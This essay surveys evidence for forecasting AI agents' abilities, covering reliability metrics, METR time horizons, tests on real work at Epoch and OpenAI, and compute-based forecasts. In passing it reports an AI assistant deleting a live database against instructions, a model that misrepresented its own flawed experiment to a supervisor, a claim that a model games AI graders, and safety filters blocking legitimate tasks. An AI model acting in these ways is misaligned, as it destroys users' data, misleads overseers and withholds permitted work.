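An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps. If it also fixes 90% of its mistakes, that chance rises to 98%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Mistakes are easier to fix in programming, where an agent can run its code, see an error and try again. Other mistakes are harder to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

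People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. Ord points out that in METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20% of them. Hamilton found something similar using a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter, κ, is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls as the task goes on. He estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. More capable models had lower failure rates overall but no better κ, so they didn't seem to be learning to recover as people do. These results persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026.

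But the curve can fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the failure rate within each group is constant. Averaged over the two groups, the agent completes 75% of 10-minute tasks, 62% of 20-minute tasks, 52% of 40-minute tasks and 47% of 80-minute tasks. Success drops quickly and then levels off because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group. The same pattern would appear if the agent became less likely to fail later in a task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The human results have the same problem, since they mix stronger and weaker workers.

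In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this argument and uses repeated runs of the same task to try to separate the two explanations. Zhao finds no clear sign that the failure rate falls over the course of a task for any model. The analysis suggests a rising rate for some leading models, but that result rests on assumptions the data can't confirm, and in METR's newer data it disappears for the leading models when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The paper has a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, so its positive findings need independent checking. Its negative finding is much safer, because the two-group example is enough to establish it: forecasters can't tell from METR's curves whether agents recover from their mistakes, and shouldn't assume that they do.

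### Succeeding every time

Researchers can measure consistency directly by giving an agent the same task several times. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It falls as k increases, whereas the similarly named pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores, which measure the chance of completing a task on all four of four attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of about 6%. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the others has a pass^4 of 50%. The second agent is far more useful to a company that can learn which tasks it completes.

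Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to simulated customers and changes their orders or flight bookings. They reported that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. These results became a standard example of how inconsistent agents were. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

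Only some users need a high pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that single-attempt success should remain a central measure because users want a task done without having to ask again. This is reasonable for someone who makes a request once. An airline that handles the same kind of refund thousands of times has more reason to care about pass^k, since customers in identical circumstances will complain if only some of them get their money.

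### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues did the broadest study of this question. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into 12 measures. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA. The GAIA tasks require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

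| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with tool failures and new formats, but rewording still caused many to fail |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Recent models' confidence was closer to their success rates, but did not always separate successes from failures |
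| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem on τ-bench |

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, the score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They conclude that reliability has lagged behind accuracy and that developers may need to work on it separately.

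That conclusion doesn't rule out a large improvement in dependability, because the researchers deliberately made their measures independent of accuracy. For each task, they calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds on one run in five and an agent that succeeds on four in five both score 0.36. If each agent had that same chance on every task, the first would have a pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five runs) of 0.03% and the second 33%.

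Separating reliability from accuracy is still defensible, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect. The study was limited to one harness per benchmark and used only 26 airline tasks, a very small sample. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the randomness in how models normally choose words, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

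Newer results are more encouraging about consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, and reports results from 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, succeeded on 46.3% of single attempts and solved 11.8% of tasks on all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58.3% and 46.9%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about a quarter between the two models, while pass^20 roughly quadrupled. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 was slightly higher than Astra's, at 47.5%. The study by Rabanser and colleagues included neither Astra nor Opus 5.

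Other recent models showed no such improvement. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 86.8% and 22.0%. The published pass^20 figures are slightly high because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still counts for 0.36. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts at 44 tasks, or 8.7%. However, this scoring method can't account for a fourfold difference between two models scored in the same way.

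Predictability can be poor even when accuracy is very high. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied some of the measures from Rabanser and colleagues to five agents built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents were tested on CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce the results of published research. On average, they succeeded on 93% of runs but reported only 32.1% confidence. Too little confidence is safer than too much, but a supervisor who checked every low-confidence result would check a lot of correct work.

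### Does growth at 50% carry over to dependable work?

Marcus objects that a chart based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance. He points out that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether progress at those standards will continue.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the time horizon doubled every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If it is right, requiring more reliability moves the forecast date later without changing the pace of progress. Ord's model might explain this, because in it halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

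The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both of a model's horizons from the same fitted curve. If every model's curve had the same slope, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of their 12 measures. The differences between slopes may therefore be mostly noise, and the 80% trend may add little information to the 50% trend. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes also falls in a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a small change in its scores could change that horizon substantially.

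Marcus is right that the chart provides no direct evidence about dependable work. But it would be odd if agents could progress from one-minute tasks to day-long ones at 50% success without also becoming more dependable on the short ones, and the Thinkingbox results show that large gains in consistency are possible. It is harder to forecast how long agents will take to go from 50% success on a task to doing it dependably.

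If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, as in METR's November 2026 update, agents would reach an even chance of completing a month-long task in late May 2027. Requiring 80% success would delay that date by seven to nine months if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and by about a year if the gap is as wide as Opus 4.5's. Requiring 99% success would delay it by 22 months on Ord's curve, to March 2029, and by 41 months on the logistic curve, to October 2030. No measurement can yet show which curve is more accurate.

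These delays could be overestimates for a user who chooses tasks carefully, because an agent that completes half the tasks of a given length completes some of them nearly every time. If four attempts at a task were independent, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each to have an even chance of succeeding at all four, and its horizon at that rate would be more than four times shorter. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's estimate that the horizon for four straight successes is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which amounts to a delay of four or five months. The user would still have to know in advance which tasks the agent can be trusted with, and the agent's own confidence is not yet a good guide. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

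## How well do agents do real work?

Epoch AI has twice tried to automate its own jobs. In its latest attempt, published on 17 November 2026, it tested six models on tasks its staff do regularly, and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had just set the index's record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

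*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the background and use the tools themselves, and Epoch graded their work by the criteria it would use for an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

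Meeting two-thirds of the criteria doesn't mean the agents are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. The criteria they met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its write-up then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, which would have misled a supervisor who read nothing else.

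Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models. But if Epoch removes every task that a model learns to do, it can keep reporting that no model meets the standard even as agents take over more of the work. Forecasts that use the test should therefore count the tasks removed as well as the scores on those that remain.

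Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small and unusual sample, and employees' first drafts get sent back too. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher who tried to automate his own job in early 2026, allowed for such revisions. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counts two rounds of staff comments as part of an AI's "first try" at an article. The agents failed all his tasks. He gave a 5% chance that an AI would write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. Another task was copying a finished article onto two websites, where an agent had trouble with the footnotes. He gave a 50% chance that an AI would do this successfully by mid-2028. These forecasts are narrow but easy to check, because Ho only has to decide whether he would use the result.

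### Research tasks at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI published success rates based on records of what its researchers actually ask agents to do, whereas Epoch chose its tasks for a test. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

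These averages cover very different kinds of work. Besides the 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for writing code to serve models, OpenAI reported 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

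For OpenAI's September figures, an AI agent reviewed the records, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome the agent couldn't determine. If those were mostly tasks whose quality is hard to judge, the published rates describe the part of research that is easiest to check.

OpenAI also warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring runs and writing serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates above. If 80% of the requests were for monitoring, the rate would be 68% with no improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September post highlights technical help and monitoring runs as uses that had grown notably since January, and agents are best at both. Changes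 in delegation could also hide some of the progress, because researchers who come to trust agents may hand over harder tasks that would take a person the same amount of time.

How often researchers ask colleagues for help is a separate check on how useful agents are. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Fewer people now post in one of the main internal channels for technical help. This is good evidence that agents' answers to such questions work, since researchers would soon go back to asking colleagues if they didn't.

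### Are benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, a critic of benchmark-based forecasts, uses these records to test the time-horizon method. He compares the length of tasks that agents should complete 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, to the length of tasks they complete inside AI companies.

He estimates a model's benchmark time horizon from its ECI score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, so the score gives a rough horizon even for models that METR hasn't measured. He estimates the real-work horizon from OpenAI's success rates and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark horizons are roughly nine and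 six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

A 33-fold gap is just over five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubles every 110 days, as in METR's November update, agents working at OpenAI would take about 18 months to reach the horizon that the benchmarks suggest they have now. Naam says the gap is widening every month, so he expects a much longer delay.

Part of the gap comes from inferring horizons instead of measuring them. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. Newer models should do better than Mythos Preview, so the true gap is probably larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

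The unit of time may also differ. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam says that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would take, this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. But OpenAI describes its unit only as "the estimated time a human would take", which could equally mean a competent outsider's time, and then no correction would be needed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whose time the classifier estimates, and OpenAI could settle that by timing some of its researchers.

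METR writes careful instructions, but a busy researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible for any agent, whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, that would cut the 80% horizon to about one-eleventh, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than half. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and it is the only figure he describes as adjusted. He says uncertainty about the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

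Whether the gap is widening also depends heavily on which success rate is used. The published rates for two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks are enough to draw a rough logistic curve for each month, if we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
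| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

These are crude estimates, especially at 80%, where the curve has to extend far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. But they suggest why Naam, who uses the 80% standard, sees so little progress. At 50%, the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks has been doubling about every five months, not far behind METR's 3.6. The gap still grew by about half in seven months, and METR's trend gives roughly 41 hours for mid-October, 19 times the figure in the table. At 80%, the horizon has barely grown, which could mean that agents aren't becoming dependable or that a fixed share of requests is impossible for any agent.

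Naam is right that forecasters can't use METR's chart to predict when agents will do real research. But faster insiders and bad requests could together explain most of his 33-fold gap, and neither would show that agents lack the abilities METR measured.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a market test by using 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good. Jones (2025) reported in October, in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects.

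About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Center also used stronger harnesses for the new models, which account for part of the gain.

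OpenAI's GDPval gives much more favorable results. It covers 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a person's on tasks that professionals based on real work. In August 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on similar OpenAI tasks. Two months later, the best agent completed only one freelance project in 40.

The two tests cover different kinds of work. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* points out that GDPval also supplies every detail a model needs in the prompt. In a real job, finding those details is much of the work. The same article reports that GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* questions whether the tasks are typical. For example, a camp director and someone at a city community centre are both recreation workers, but one may spend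 the day on activities and equipment rentals and the other on schedules and paperwork.

OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. Without a starting score, this gain is almost useless for forecasting, because a rise from 40% to 46% would mean something very different from a rise from 90% to 96%.

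Other benchmarks make agents find the information themselves. AA-Briefcase, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, reproduces projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. In one task from GDPx, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts behind the purchase of a snack company. BankerToolBench covers the work of junior investment bankers, and agents have to produce spreadsheets and slides. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun and colleagues at Berkeley created Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

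| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Assignments from working professionals | Task completed | About 25% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | Task passed in a single attempt | 12% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from projects lasting weeks | Every criterion met | 3% |
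| BankerToolBench | 100 tasks averaging five hours | Ready to send to a client | 0% |

The figures come from different months, and so from different models, and they depend on which kinds of work were tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say they left out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on those where the best models matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. A 12% score on GDPx therefore doesn't measure performance on office work in general. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, though a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it.

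The strictness of the pass mark matters even more. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. BankerToolBench averages 150 criteria per task. On a task with that many, a model with an independent 99% chance of meeting each criterion would meet them all only 22% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 86% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a score can stay near zero through years of improvement and then climb quickly. Extrapolating from the flat period would predict that climb much too late.

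### Does unfinished work save time?

Work that a client would reject can still be useful to the person who has to finish it. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, the bankers judged that 13% of agents' results on BankerToolBench needed light edits, 19% moderate ones and 41% major rework, while 27% were unusable. More than half of the bankers would still have used the results as a starting point, though this doesn't show whether they would finish sooner.

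In 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial tested early-2025 models with a small group of developers who knew their own code unusually well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to save them a lot of time and didn't want to risk working without it. AI helped less with the remaining tasks, so the raw results probably understate the benefit.

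Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes timing individual tasks misleading. If a task takes a developer one hour alone and two hours with an agent, she can still finish twice as many tasks in a day by running four agents in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time.

The most durable result of METR's trial is probably that developers misjudged their own speed, because much of the evidence for AI's usefulness comes from asking users. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. These answers show that the staff value the agents highly, but METR's trial is a reason not to convert them into an estimate of how much faster the staff work.

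METR has also found that maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The tests check whether a change fixes the fault, but maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and whether it duplicates something the project already has. This finding gives some support to the suspicion that automatic scoring overstates agents' abilities, but one comparison can't show whether the overstatement is growing.

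### Why agents do worse at work than on tests

An agent may lack information that an employee would have. It may do work that nobody can check quickly, so training hasn't taught it what good work looks like. Or it may do its part well and then have to wait for the rest of the organisation. These problems lead to different forecasts, because better access to company files could supply the missing information within a year or two, while the other two problems could outlast several generations of models.

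The best evidence that agents fail because they lack context is that models do much better on GDPval, where somebody has gathered the facts for them, than on tests with thousands of files. The tests also differ in length and difficulty, so a fairer experiment would give agents the same task with and without the relevant facts collected in advance. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models miss whole files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. The information is available in these tests, so agents lack the ability to find it and see why it matters. In a real workplace, they would also need facts that nobody has written down.

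Some failures have little to do with missing context. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it enough examples of its house style to show what it wanted. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern across their tasks, with better results on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or learning from examples.

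We would expect that if training works best where a program can grade the result. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a blogger's impression, but training against imperfect graders could well have that effect.

OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well. Agents succeed at writing code for serving models only a quarter of the time, even though a program can at least partly test that code. They succeed at communication tasks, which have no such test, 69% of the time. Serving code may just be harder, or the classifier may readily count a well-written message as a success. Either way, how easy a task is to check doesn't by itself predict how well agents do it.

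Slow feedback makes some work especially hard to judge. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, describes asking the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The demonstration is impressive, but whether the work was good depends on whether anyone pays for the newsletter, and that could take a year to find out. Developers training a model and forecasters measuring one can't easily use a result that arrives so late.

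Because of organisational bottlenecks, successful agents may have less effect than their success rates suggest. OpenAI says its overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because computing power is limited and the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. If a team spends 40% of its time writing code and agents make that five times faster, its projects still take 68% as long as before. Organisational bottlenecks can't explain why agents fail the Remote Labor Index or GDPx, because agents don't have to wait for colleagues in those tests.

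Poor work can also create a bottleneck. Jones cites a survey in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received "workslop", low-quality AI-generated work, in the previous month, and that they or a colleague had to redo it. The organisations behind the survey estimated the cost at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 a worker. That is noticeable, but far less than the value of a tool that saves each worker even an hour a week.

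I would weight these explanations differently for different questions.

 

Missing context and unverifiable quality matter most when forecasting what agents will be able to do, and the Epoch graphic suggests that better access to files won't be enough. For forecasts of economic effects, the bottlenecks matter at least as much as these two problems.

### Is the gap closing?

Agents are quickly getting better at real work. The best automation rate on freelance projects was 2.5% in October 2025 and rose sixfold in about eight months, so a judgment that agents were useless for paid projects, based on the earlier figure, would have been out of date within a year. The success rate on OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and Epoch has handed part of one task to a model.

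But benchmark scores have been rising too, and there is no good evidence that performance on real work is catching up. On the rough curves above, agents' time horizon on OpenAI's tasks fell further behind METR's trend between March and October, modestly at 50% success and severely at 80%. It is better to extrapolate from the real-work figures directly. If the 50% horizon doubled every five months from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, agents would reach an even chance of completing a month-long research task at OpenAI in May 2029, two years later than METR's trend suggests. If it doubled every 110 days, they would get there around the end of August 2028.

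Two months of data from one company are weak evidence for either date, and the mix of tasks could change again. OpenAI's next updates will provide an early test. Agents should be completing half of the four- to eight-hour tasks by about mid-March 2027 on the faster path and by early May on the slower one.

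## What can be forecast from computing power and combined test scores?

Forecasts based on METR's time horizon extrapolate from past results. Forecasters using an older method start from inputs, mainly the computation used to train a model, and estimate when developers will be able to afford enough of it. Others combine many benchmark results into one score per model and extrapolate the trend in that score. Training computation and combined scores both cover a longer period than any single benchmark can.

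### From a brain to a date

A compute-based forecast is a chain of estimates. The forecaster first estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with human-level abilities, using the algorithms of some base year. She then projects how much developers will spend on their largest training run, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year in which

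spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement

The left-hand side is effective compute, the amount of computation that a training run would need to get the same result with the base-year algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a run with the same number of operations has twice the effective compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

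Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No system at the time came close, so she used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train one. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Counting the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history gives about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to three estimates between these extremes. They assume a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

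Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. He noted that Moravec used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level computers by about 2010. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. By then she was using a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and thought it more likely that networks could learn what they needed from quick feedback.

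Of her assumptions, the one about algorithms now looks least accurate. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold every year, halving about every four and a half months. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction per year.

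The table below shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and assumes a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range. It also assumes that physical computation doubles every nine months, a figure that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement met |
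|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate from Ho and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 2046 |
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 3.3-fold | 2040 |
| 6-fold (central estimate from Ho and colleagues) | 15-fold | 2029 |
| 50-fold (their highest estimate) | 126-fold | 2025 |

The forecast in the last row was wrong, because AI had not transformed the world by the end of 2025. Either algorithms improved more slowly than the row assumes, or the requirement is higher. A forecaster can't tell from the missed date which assumption to correct, and could postpone the date indefinitely by raising the requirement.

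The hardware forecasts are better supported. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of computation, electricity and training data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks in each. According to Sarma and colleagues, compute-based models now give central dates in the 2030s. They recommend that independent groups test these models as rigorously as scientists test climate models, partly by comparing the models' predictions with what happens.

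### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to do without the brain in *The Direct Approach* (2023). They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will perform from how much its developers put into it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/T^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and T is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The other two terms together are the excess loss, which shrinks as developers add computation.

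Barnett and Besiroglu related the excess loss to how well a model can pass for a human writer. Suppose an ideal judge reads a text that a person wrote and tries to decide whether it came from a person or the model. With each token, the natural logarithm of her odds that a person wrote it rises on average by the excess loss, L − E. To reach odds of 100 to 1, she needs a rise of about 4.6, so if the excess loss is 0.1, she needs about 46 tokens, a sentence or two. If she still can't tell after 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, the model can write papers that pass for human work and can presumably do the thinking that goes into them. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the computation needed to bring the excess loss down that far as an upper bound on what such research requires, since a model might do excellent research without perfectly imitating a researcher's writing.

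Real judges notice much less than an ideal one would, so the method needs a correction for human inattention. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes about three million times as much computation. A tenfold error in the correction therefore changes the estimated computing requirement by a factor of about three million. Even if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that would move the forecast date by five and a half years.

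The weakest step in this approach is predicting performance on tasks from loss. Loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, and it doesn't measure which tasks a model can do. A correct proof and a proof with one false step may differ by only a few tokens, so a model could become much better at proofs while its loss hardly changed. Pimpale and colleagues cite a study by Owen, who found that training computation predicted the total score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual ones. On some tasks, scores have risen suddenly as models grew, although researchers later found that many of these jumps depend on the scoring rule.

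Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further, because it can greatly improve an agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A forecast based only on text loss would miss that improvement.

### How overlapping benchmarks form one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from benchmark results, so it doesn't have to guess what a given loss allows a model to do. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method behind it. For each model m and benchmark b they assume that

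performance = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. It is higher when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

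Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if other models have been tested on both. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and A has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on A, so its capability is 1. It scores only 27% on B, so B's difficulty is 2. A new model scores 73% on B, so its capability is 3. The formula then predicts that it would score 95% on A, although it has never been tested on A. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so at least two models of different capability must be tested on both benchmarks.

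Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with three or fewer results. The published index uses the same method on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The best models' scores on the index have risen in a nearly straight line over time. The formula doesn't use dates or computation, so the method did not force the scores into this shape. Lewis's objection that no scale of AI progress has equal units applies only partly to the index, because on any one benchmark an extra point always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But the factor differs between benchmarks, and a point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work.

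The index inherits the faults of the benchmarks in it. The formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%, but faulty questions make that impossible. Many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also make its questions count double.

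### How fast is the index rising?

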